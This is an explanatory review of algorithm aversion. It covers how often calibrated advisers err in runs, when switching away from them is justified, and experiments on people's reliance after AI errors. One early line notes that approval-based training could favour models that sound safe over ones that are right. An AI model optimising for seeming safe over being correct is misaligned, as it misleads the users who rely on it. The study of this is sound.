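# Whether people abandon well-calibrated AI advisers after visible runs of errors

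## Why a well-calibrated adviser errs in runs, and how much that should lower trust

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human source over an algorithm that is at least as good, often after seeing the algorithm err. Researchers have found it with statistical forecasting models and with AI systems. They have also found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Leffrang's dissertation *Imperfections of Machine Learning* (2025) cites four reviews that found the evidence on the two tendencies inconclusive.

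Abandoning an AI adviser matters most when the adviser is more accurate than the person it advises. Such an adviser can state its confidence correctly and still make several mistakes in a row, and the person may then stop using it and make worse decisions. Runs of mistakes could also affect how AI models are trained, because companies train many models partly on whether users approve of the answers. If users punish a visible run of mistakes more than it deserves, training could favour models that sound safe over models that are right.

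In this section, the adviser is the AI system, statistical model or person that gives a recommendation, and the overseer is the person or body that decides whether to follow it. Abandonment means that the overseer stops using the adviser or picks another source for all later decisions. An overseer who abandons an adviser after three errors in a row may be mistaking chance for a fault, or may have correctly noticed a real one. To tell these apart, the overseer has to know how often a sound adviser produces such a run and what the run implies about its next answer. Most experiments vary the adviser's accuracy or let people see it err, and few vary its calibration or the length of the run, so the standard for judging abandonment has to come from probability theory first.

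### Calibration and accuracy

An adviser is well calibrated if it is right about as often as it says it will be, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. For predictions of a yes-or-no event, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) puts the condition this way:

E[y | p(x) = v] = v, for every probability v that the predictor ever outputs.

Here x is the case, p(x) is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives rain a 60% chance.

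A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Suppose it rains on half the days of the year and the forecaster says "50%" every morning. The forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that any predictor that always outputs the base rate, regardless of the case, is calibrated. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) credits this observation to the statisticians DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid. They call the quality these forecasts lack refinement, which is also known as sharpness.

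The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that the score splits into a term for calibration and a term for sharpness. In the half-rainy climate, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, while a calibrated forecaster who says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest scores 0.16. Both are calibrated, so the gap comes entirely from sharpness. Sharpness can also outweigh a calibration fault. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes a predictor that is nearly always certain and right but occasionally says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. Although miscalibrated, it serves at least as well in every decision problem as a calibrated forecaster who only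 repeats the base rate.

Simeone proves that an overseer who sees only a calibrated adviser's probabilities can do no better than to take them at face value and choose the best action given them. This guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to any particular case or week.

An overseer also cannot check calibration from a handful of answers. An adviser that correctly states 80% confidence in each of ten claims will get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, when earlier calibration measures are applied to finite records, a forecaster who always states the base rate scores at least as well as one who honestly reports better information. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence that an adviser is worth having. The overseer also needs to know how often the adviser is right and how often the alternative would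 be right.

### How experiments measure reliance

Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the advice, which can differ from the trust the person reports. Most experiments measure it with a format that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant then travels:

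weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In Leffrang's worked example, a participant first estimates 40, the adviser says 50, and the participant settles on 42, so the weight of advice is 2/10, or 0.2. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

Studies differ in how they calculate the weight given to advice in awkward cases. Leffrang takes absolute values of the numerator and denominator and caps the result at 1. Under that rule, a participant who moves away from the advice, from 40 to 38, gets a weight of +0.2, while the signed formula gives −0.2. The ratio is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops rounds with a gap under five units and truncates the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. Its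 average weights by participant are 0.38 for a company's AI adviser, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A pooled regression, in which rounds with large gaps count for more, gives 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the personal one, which reverses their order. A difference of a few hundredths between two studies may be due entirely to how they calculate the weight.

When the answer is a category rather than a number, researchers use other measures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to match the advice.

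Neither number shows whether following the advice was wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and adds that a person who follows an accurate system on everything is merely complying with it. This standard is demanding because meeting it depends on knowledge the overseer did not have. If an overseer is right 65% of the time, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and nothing in a given case hints at which answers are wrong, following every recommendation yields 80% correct decisions. Following a random 80% of them, to match the adviser's accuracy, and deciding the rest alone yields 77%. Full compliance is the best policy here, even though one in five of the followed answers is wrong.

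Abandonment is similarly hard to measure. A low weight of advice on one question reflects a judgement about that question, so to observe abandonment, an experiment must let people choose a source for later decisions, as the founding experiments on algorithm aversion did. To call that choice a mistake, the researcher has to ask what the overseer could reasonably have expected when choosing.

### How often a sound adviser errs several times in a row

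Calibration determines how often an adviser errs at each level of stated confidence, but not the order in which the errors occur. Suppose first that errors are independent, so a mistake on one case doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next.

*Long Run Predictions* (Schilling, 1994) gives a quick way to estimate the longest run of errors. A run can start only at the beginning or after a correct answer. An adviser that is right 80% of the time gives about 160 correct answers in 200 cases. An error follows about a fifth of these, which makes about 32 runs of at least one error. About a fifth of those runs continue to a second error, leaving 6.4, and a fifth of those continue to a third, leaving 1.3. We should therefore expect roughly one run of at least three errors. In general, with n cases and an error rate q, the typical longest run is the logarithm of n(1 − q) to the base 1/q, which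 here is just over 3.

The exact probability takes a short recursion. Let a(n) be the chance that n cases contain no run of k errors. A sequence that avoids such a run must open with some number j of errors, from 0 to k − 1, and then a correct answer, after which the remaining n − 1 − j cases must avoid one too. So

a(n) = the sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of q^j (1 − q) a(n − 1 − j), with a(n) = 1 whenever n is below k.

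With q = 0.2, k = 3 and n = 200, a(200) is about 0.27, so the adviser has about a 73% chance of at least one run of three errors. The same recursion gives the other entries below.

| Adviser's accuracy | At least 3 errors in a row in 200 cases | At least 4 in a row | At least 5 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 70% | 98% | 68% | 29% |

Runs of errors are less likely when a person has seen the adviser handle only a few cases, but they are still not unusual. For the adviser that is right 80% of the time, the chance of three errors in a row is 11% within 20 cases, 27% within 50 and 47% within 100.

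These figures treat every case as equally hard. A more refined adviser states different confidence on different cases, which helps the overseer judge how surprising a run of errors is. A record of only right and wrong answers doesn't show this. If a calibrated adviser gives three answers in a row with 60% confidence each, all three will be wrong 6.4% of the time. At 95% confidence each, that happens once in 8,000 times.

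People tend to expect fewer and shorter runs than chance produces. Schilling reports that most people asked to write down a random-looking series of coin tosses avoid strings of more than four or five heads. Yet 63% of real series of 250 tosses contain a string of seven or more heads. An overseer with the same intuition will be suspicious of an ordinary run of errors.

### When switching becomes reasonable

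Suppose first that the adviser's accuracy is fixed but the overseer doesn't know it exactly. The adviser has given 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and then makes four more errors. The best estimate of its accuracy falls from 80% to 80/104, or 77%. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives 76%. If the alternative is a human who is right 65% of the time, dropping the adviser loses more than ten correct decisions in every hundred. The overseer should keep the adviser until it has made 24 consecutive errors, when its observed accuracy first falls below 65%.

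No sensible person would wait that long, because an adviser's accuracy can change. A data feed can fail, or a developer can replace the model. Leffrang lists data drift, in which the world moves away from the data that trained the model, among the ordinary causes of machine error. When a fault is possible, the latest answers provide information that the long record does not.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much a run of errors should lower trust. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the adviser has broken, and that a broken adviser is right only 40% of the time. A sound adviser errs on 20% of cases and a broken one on 60%, so each error multiplies the odds of a fault by 60/20 = 3. After three errors in a row, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 27 to 99, which is a 21% chance of a fault, and the expected accuracy of the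 next answer is 71%. After four, the odds are 81 to 99, a 45% chance, and expected accuracy falls to 62%. The human who is right 65% of the time becomes the better choice only after the fourth error.

Each correct answer halves the odds that the adviser is broken, because a broken adviser answers correctly half as often as a sound one. After three errors, one correct answer and another error, the adviser's expected accuracy is 68%, still above the human's 65%. An overseer who remembers only that "it got four out of five wrong" and stops using the adviser has given up slightly too early.

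Whether to switch depends heavily on how good the alternative is and how likely a fault was before the run began, neither of which can be learned from the run itself. The table shows how many consecutive errors it takes for switching to become the better choice, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Chance of a fault before the run | Alternative right 50% of the time | Alternative right 65% | Alternative right 75% |
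|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8th error | 6th error | 5th error |
| 1% | 6th | 4th | 3rd |
| 5% | 4th | 3rd | 1st |

A single error can justify switching when faults are common and a nearly equal alternative is available, while seven in a row can be too few when the alternative is a coin toss. The severity of the fault also matters. If a broken adviser is still right 60% of the time, each error only doubles the odds that it is broken, and the overseer with the 65% alternative should keep it until the ninth error in a row. If a broken adviser is still right 70% of the time, no run of errors justifies switching to that alternative.

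Using a single prior chance of a fault is a simplification, because an adviser can break at any time. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gives a rule that allows for this. If h is the chance of a break before each case, the overseer adds h to the current odds of a fault, divides by 1 − h, and multiplies by the factor for the new observation (3 for an error, ½ for a correct answer). After a long stretch of correct answers, switching becomes reasonable at the third consecutive error if h is 1%, and at the fifth if h is 0.1%.

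The arithmetic above applies to the next decision and rarely justifies abandoning the adviser for good. If the overseer switches to the human after the fourth error but keeps checking the adviser's recommendations, one correct recommendation halves the odds of a fault and lifts expected accuracy back to 68%, and the overseer should return to the adviser. An overseer who stops checking never sees that evidence. Leaving permanently therefore requires either much stronger evidence of a fault or a real burden in continuing to check.

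The standard also assumes that the overseer wants the largest share of correct decisions. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker who cares about appearing skilled. In equilibrium, the worker rationally overrides the algorithm even when the worker's own information is less accurate, because constant deference would suggest that the worker adds nothing. These overrides make the forecasts worse for the employer but serve the worker's career. An experiment that only counts overrides therefore cannot distinguish mistakes from attempts to protect a reputation.

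### Errors that share a cause

Assuming that errors are independent was convenient, but real advisers' errors often aren't. An adviser might be right on 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones. In a batch of 160 ordinary and 40 unusual cases, it would get 160 of the 200 right, so it would be perfectly calibrated over the batch if it stated 80% confidence throughout. But if the unusual cases arrived together, as they would if a hospital began admitting a new kind of patient, the chance of five errors in a row among those 40 cases would be about 76%. If errors were independent at the overall rate, only 5% of batches would contain such a run.

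The adviser's average accuracy in this example still matches its stated confidence, but it lacks refinement. A sharper adviser would have stated 90% on the ordinary cases and 40% on the unusual ones, which would have warned the overseer to expect the run of errors. If the human alternative is right 65% of the time on both kinds of case, using the human for the unusual cases and the adviser for the rest gives 85% correct decisions, compared with 80% for keeping the adviser throughout and 65% for dropping it altogether. The run is therefore good evidence against the adviser only on the unusual cases. If the human also struggles with those, even the partial switch may gain nothing.

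A run of errors is also weaker evidence of a fault when the errors share a cause. Three independent errors multiply the odds of a fault by 27. But suppose that once a sound adviser has erred, the same gap in its knowledge gives it a 50% chance of erring on each similar case. It then makes three errors in a row 5% of the time instead of 0.8%, and the run multiplies the odds of a fault by only about 4. An overseer who initially put the chance of a fault at 1% would now put it near 4%. The three errors are only slightly stronger evidence than one error would be. The overseer still has reason to be careful with the next similar case, where even a sound adviser has a 50% chance of erring, but not yet to abandon the adviser.

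### Tests for a broken adviser

Statisticians formalized this reasoning for factories, where an inspector has to decide whether a machine has gone wrong or has just produced a few bad parts. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, multiplies together the factors for successive observations and stops when the product crosses an upper or lower limit. The inspector sets the limits by choosing an acceptable rate for each kind of wrong verdict. If an overseer accepts a 1% chance of judging a sound adviser broken and a 10% chance of judging a broken one sound, the upper limit is 0.90/0.01 = 90. Four errors in a row give a product of 81, just below the limit, and after a fifth the overseer judges the adviser broken. Raising the 1% to 5% lowers the limit to 18, so three errors are enough. Four correct answers in a row are enough to judge the adviser sound.

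Wald's test assumes that the adviser was either sound or broken from the start. E. S. Page's 1954 cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, allows for a break at an unknown time. It uses the same running product but resets it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Without the reset, a long good record would push the product so low that a new fault could go undetected for a long time. With an alarm limit of 90, a sound adviser will go at least 90 cases on average before it sets off a false alarm. An overseer who wants an average of at least 1,000 cases can set the limit at 1,000, and an unbroken run of errors from the reset point then triggers the alarm at the seventh error.

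Neither test accounts for how good the alternative is. The user has to do that when setting the limits, and can use the Bayesian calculation to do it. With a 1% prior chance of a fault and a human who is right 65% of the time, switching to the human is better once the product passes about 59. The tests also need an estimate of how badly a broken adviser performs, which few overseers have.

They are very useful in practice because the overseer chooses the limit before looking. People usually go wrong by searching a long history for its worst stretch and then asking how likely that stretch was. An adviser that is right 80% of the time has a 0.8% chance of erring on all of three cases named in advance, but a 73% chance of erring on three in a row somewhere in 200 cases. Schilling gives the example of a roulette wheel at Monte Carlo that came up black 26 times in a row one night in 1913. The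 chance of that in 26 particular spins is about 1 in 68 million. But Schilling estimates that honest wheels have made half a billion spins in all, and the expected longest run of one colour over that many spins is 27.

The same selection happens across people. If 1,000 overseers each use the 80% adviser on 200 cases, about 50 of them will see five errors in a row, and those 50 are the ones who will have a run to report. An overseer looking back should at least include the cases that came after the run. If three errors are followed by ten correct answers, the chance that the adviser broke before the run and stayed broken is below one in 3,000.

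### How people compare with the standard

Laboratory work on detecting change suggests that people miss this standard in a predictable direction. Massey and Wu (2003), in *Understanding under- and over-reaction*, showed participants coloured balls that a computer drew from one of two bins. The computer always started with a mostly red bin and could switch permanently to a mostly blue one at any point. Participants knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch. In one experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of each next ball and earned 9 cents per correct prediction. Since both kinds of mistake cost the same, a participant should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the condition with the most stable system and the least informative balls (60% red in one bin, 40% in the other), participants started predicting blue when the probability of a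 switch averaged only 11%. In the least stable condition with the most informative balls, they waited until it averaged 88%. Across all conditions, they revised their predictions on 16.1% of trials, compared with 10.8% for a perfect Bayesian.

Massey and Wu attribute this to system neglect, in which people respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to how reliable and stable the source is. People tend to over-react to signals from stable, noisy sources, and a good adviser that errs fairly often but seldom breaks is such a source. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found the same pattern in a task closer to business practice. People forecasting a time series over-reacted to their forecast errors when the environment was relatively stable.

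Practice reduced system neglect only modestly in a study by Li and colleagues. Each of 240 students worked with a single system for 20 rounds of ten draws, and learned after each round whether a switch had happened and, if so, when. The students earned 14.7% less than a Bayesian would have. Most of the learning took place with highly informative signals, where students had at first reacted too little. Over-reaction was among the strongest in a condition where each blue ball tripled the odds of a switch and the chance of a switch was 2% per draw. That condition is close to the adviser in the example above, whose errors each triple the odds of a fault. However, nobody in these experiments was judging an adviser, stated confidence played no part, and the participants knew the chance of a switch, which an overseer of a real AI system usually has to guess.

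People can also make the opposite mistake and put a real fault down to bad luck, when it has not occurred to them that there could be a fault. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* describes a gambling task with six options whose odds sometimes jumped. In two versions, the instructions did not mention the jumps but told participants to watch for features that had been left out. Participants generally failed to notice the jumps. One of them recalled putting a string of bad outcomes from a favourite option down to bad luck, when its odds had changed, and explained, "I tried to be rational and stay since it was the good one."

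## Choosing a worse human forecaster after seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) made the term popular. In its five studies, with 2,367 participants, people chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or those of a less accurate human would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model forecast and err chose it less often than those who had not.

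### The five studies

In Study 1, participants played business school admissions officers. They read real application data on past MBA students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile among classmates. The ranking combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. The experimenters told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had used hundreds of past students to build a statistical model that made the same forecasts from the same kind of data.

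The experimenters then split participants at random into four conditions. In the model condition, people saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, each followed by the student's true percentile. In the human condition, they made 15 forecasts of their own and got the same feedback. People in the model-and-human condition saw both sets of forecasts, and the control condition skipped this stage. Everyone then had ten more students to forecast, and each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. Before starting, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count towards the bonus for all ten students.

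In Study 2, Dietvorst and colleagues put everyone in the model-and-human condition and compared three bonus rules. In Studies 3a and 3b, the model outperformed people by a much wider margin. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as the number of major airports, and their choice of forecaster applied to a single forecast. The researchers ran Study 3b, a larger repeat of 3a, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In Study 4, each participant saw exactly what one Study 1 participant had seen, then chose between the model and that other person.

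| Study | Participants | Forecasts seen before choosing | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | 15 students | Oneself | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | 15 students | Oneself | 22.6 percentiles | 29.1 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | 10 states | Oneself | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | 10 states | Oneself | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
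| 4 | 354 | 15 students | Another participant | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles |

The average errors in the table come from the model-and-human conditions. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% more in the airline task. In every condition of every study, participants would have earned more on average by using the model's forecasts than by using the human ones. In Study 1, they would have earned $1.78 with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with their own.

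Of the 741 people who saw both the model and the human forecast, 610 saw the model finish with the smaller average error. Yet the people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model. In all four studies that allowed the comparison, they chose it significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform. Seeing the human err did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human.

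The size of the effect varied a lot between studies. The published test statistics imply that seeing both forecasters lowered the share choosing the model by at most about 41 percentage points in Study 1, 24 in Study 4, 16 in Study 3b and 13 in Study 3a. The drop was smaller in the airline task, where the model's lead was larger, although the two tasks also differed in other ways. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only people who had seen the model outperform the human, the drop was no longer statistically significant in Study 3a (p = 0.11) but remained significant in the larger Study 3b.

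In Study 1, people who had seen the model also had less confidence in it, rating their confidence at 2.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among people who had not seen it. Confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 in all four conditions. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that this lower confidence in the model partly explains why fewer people chose it. But participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

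### Whether the participants were wrong to switch

A run of errors can justify switching when the adviser may have become less accurate. That could not happen in these studies, because the model was a fixed formula and the experimenters drew every case at random from the same pool. Participants only had to work out whether the model was more accurate than the alternative.

In Study 1, they also estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles of the truth. The bottom row of the table gives the actual rates for the forecasts that counted towards the bonus.

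| What participants had seen | Average estimate for the model | Average estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts only | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts only | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen only the model's forecasts were right to think less of it, since people in the control condition expected more than twice as many accurate forecasts as it delivered. But they were wrong to leave their estimate of their own accuracy almost unchanged. If a model built on data from hundreds of students often misses by 20 percentiles, the task is hard, and a newcomer should expect to miss by at least as much. Because they didn't draw that conclusion, it made sense for them to choose their own forecasts over the model's.

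People who had seen both forecasters still believed, on average, that the model was more accurate, but they were reluctant to choose it. In Study 3b, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. Seeing the model perform therefore reduced support for it in a way that beliefs about perfect forecasts cannot explain. But a majority of these participants still chose it, so "abandonment" describes only some of them.

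Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Study 2 suggests that confidence in one's own ability affects this choice. When a forecast only had to come within 20 percentiles to earn the dollar, participants were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, though their confidence in the model was about the same as under the stricter rules. Self-confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in Study 4, where the alternative to the model was a stranger.

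Some people who chose the human had not seen the model do better. The sample sizes in the published tests show that 29 of the 90 people in Study 1's model-and-human condition did not see the model outperform the human. They probably still should have chosen the model, because it was built on hundreds of students and they had seen only fifteen forecasts, but their mistake was milder. Without them, the largest possible drop in Study 1 shrinks from about 41 points to about 33.

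By this standard the average participant made a costly error. The studies cannot show how people respond to a run of errors. Participants saw 10 or 15 randomly drawn forecasts of mixed quality, and errors were measured as distances from the true value, with no clear cutoff between right and wrong. Nobody compared three bad forecasts in a row with three spread out. The forecasts also came without confidence levels, so participants could not tell whether the model was well calibrated or give less weight to its low-confidence forecasts.

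Two other features of the design limit what the studies can show about abandonment. The model made errors in every condition where participants watched it forecast, so the studies cannot fully separate the effect of seeing errors from the effect of watching the model at all. Participants also had to accept or reject the model outright, and could not use it for only some cases, average its forecast with their own, or return to it later.

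### Preferences before anyone has seen an error

People who know nothing about an algorithm's past performance often favour its advice over other people's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants identical advice and varied only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, then received an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), attributed either to an algorithm or to the average of earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the estimate was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The gap was similar when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26).

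Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the results of the attraction experiment, with a prize for accuracy. On average, they predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, the opposite of the actual result.

These results are compatible with the 2015 studies, because Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy. One of their experiments reused only the control condition of the airline task from Study 3a, in which people choose before seeing any forecasts. Of the participants who chose between the algorithm and their own estimate, 66% picked the algorithm, compared with 88% of those who chose between the algorithm and another participant's estimate. The 22-point difference roughly indicates how much people favour their own judgement even when they have seen no errors.

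Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and advice to 301 lay people and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, and they were less accurate than the lay people when the advice came from the algorithm.

Other experiments that varied only the source have also failed to find aversion. In a preregistered online experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants judged whether answers to five economic questions were correct. They did not systematically favour answers attributed to human economists over those attributed to AI chatbots. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2022), clients preferred to delegate to investment algorithms over finance professionals, including professionals whose pay was aligned with the client's interests. Neither result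 shows how people respond after the source has made a visible mistake.

### When the computer and the person both give bad advice

In the 2015 studies, the human's errors were larger than the model's, so the two forecasters never made matching mistakes. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) came closer to a matched comparison. Participants made 14 forecasts with advice from either a computer or a person, and the adviser gave bad advice on the seventh. Participants showed no general preference for human advice, but after the bad advice, those advised by the computer reduced their use of advice significantly more than those advised by a person.

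This experiment directly measures how people react to an error, but only to a single one. It is hard to say whether the participants overreacted, because six good recommendations are a short record and they had no way to know how likely a fault was. The unequal treatment is easier to question, though even that could be reasonable if people expect a person to learn from a mistake and a program to repeat it. In all four studies where Dietvorst and colleagues asked about this, participants rated the human as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. But that belief was no reason to choose the human in those studies, because nobody received feedback on the forecasts that counted, so nobody could learn from them.

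In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), young adults acting as investors could tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference about who produced them. After seeing errors, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the manager. This is the most direct evidence against the 2015 explanation, because the study tested the same claim about errors.

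The investors in Germann and Merkle's study made a different mistake. They could not separate skill from luck when judging the two intermediaries, which slowed their move to the algorithm. An overseer who reads too much into short-term results can stay with a lucky human as easily as leave an unlucky algorithm. The setting may also explain why investors lost no more confidence in the algorithm than in the human after errors. Investors expect even good managers to lose money sometimes, so a bad return looks less like a malfunction than a bad forecast does.

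### How large the algorithm's errors look beside the human's

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), which shares its main title with Prahl and Van Swol's article, describes two experiments that tested whether people abandon an algorithm because it erred or because it seemed to err more than a human would. The experiments varied the size of the error an AI or a human forecaster had made. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. Participants withdrew their support when the AI's error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not merely when the AI did worse than they had expected.

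Another version of *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* adds a case in which participants learned that the AI and the human had made the same previous error, and they did not abandon the AI. The paper concludes that people were quite rationally updating their view of the forecasters' relative competence. This reasoning is close to the standard for justified switching, which also depends on how good the alternative is.

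This account fits part of the 2015 evidence well. Participants in Study 1 who had seen only the model came to believe they were more accurate than it was, so its errors had exceeded what they expected of a human. The results from the model-and-human conditions are harder to explain, because most participants saw the human make larger errors and still became less willing to choose the model. How people learn about errors may matter. In the relative-error experiments, participants were told about a forecaster's previous error, which is easy to compare with another figure. In the 2015 studies, they watched forecasts one at a time and had to judge for themselves which forecaster was better. Neither set of experiments compared the two formats, so this remains a guess.

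### What the reviews measure

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as algorithm aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some researchers use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. A review using the broader definition will include many experiments in which participants never saw an algorithm perform.

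The largest reviews mainly cover preferences. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and thought the decision didn't need to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise, they favoured humans (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) says people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy and job interviews.

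In this framework, errors could matter by lowering an algorithm's perceived capability. Forecasting needs no personal touch, so people should favour a model until its mistakes convince them that a human would do better. This agrees with the relative-error experiments, but the meta-analysis did not test it. Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, so measured appreciation may overstate how much people would rely on an AI adviser.

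*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI. The average response was mildly negative (d = −0.21). It became less negative over time, especially for judgements of performance and competence, and approached zero in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other physical forms of AI, whereas the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body.

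An average near zero measures how people respond to AI compared with humans, so it doesn't mean that they have become more forgiving of an AI's mistakes. People can favour an algorithm at first and still drop it quickly once it errs. Logg and colleagues' participants and those in the 2015 control conditions mostly favoured the algorithm or were indifferent, while people who had watched the model perform turned away from it.

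Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, is more useful on reactions to performance, though it is a selective survey of experimental economics and gives no pooled estimate. It covers Germann and Merkle's result and a forecasting study in which repeated feedback reduced aversion. It also describes a study by Chevrier and colleagues in which people's choice of forecaster depended more on expected payoffs than on the frequency or size of the forecaster's errors. In another experiment by Chevrier and colleagues, participants were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result.

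Irlenbusch also cites evidence that people dislike handing over decisions to anyone. Ivanova-Stenzel found that participants underused both human and AI agents, even when those agents were demonstrably better. This dislike could explain some of the reluctance in Studies 1 to 3b, where choosing the model meant giving up one's own judgement. It cannot explain Study 4, where participants gave up their own judgement whichever forecaster they chose and were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it err.

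## How reliance changes over repeated advice and consecutive errors

In most of the experiments described so far, people chose between two sources once. Someone who works with an AI adviser decides whether to rely on it with every answer, so trust can fall gradually, recover, or stay the same because the person doesn't notice the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of this so far. In three of its four experiments, some participants consulted a language model that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row.

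### Four wrong answers in a row

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and the average participant got 49% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In Experiment 1, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. After each conversation, participants learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

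Experiment 2 left out the feedback. Experiment 3 randomly assigned participants to feedback or no feedback. It was also a harder test for the adviser, because the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. The table shows the share of participants whose final answer to that question matched the adviser's.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Experiment 1, feedback | Experiment 2, no feedback | Experiment 3, feedback | Experiment 3, no feedback |
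|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people clearly relied less on an adviser that had given wrong answers. But in Experiment 1, most still took its answer after four confirmed errors, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Part of the explanation is that they had little idea of the answer to the fifth question (their average confidence was 21%). Jones and colleagues estimate that 40% would have switched by chance.

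Reliance on the always-wrong and half-right advisers fell over the first four questions. Participants had been about 91% confident in their initial answers to these questions. When the always-wrong adviser disagreed with them, they followed its advice 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. The rate fell from 77% to 54% for the half-right adviser and rose from 80% to 95% for the always-right one. These figures are rough because each participant disagreed with the adviser on only two of the four questions, so each percentage for the always-wrong adviser comes from about 18 people. The 35% reflects reliance after three errors, since participants had not yet learned the result of the fourth question.

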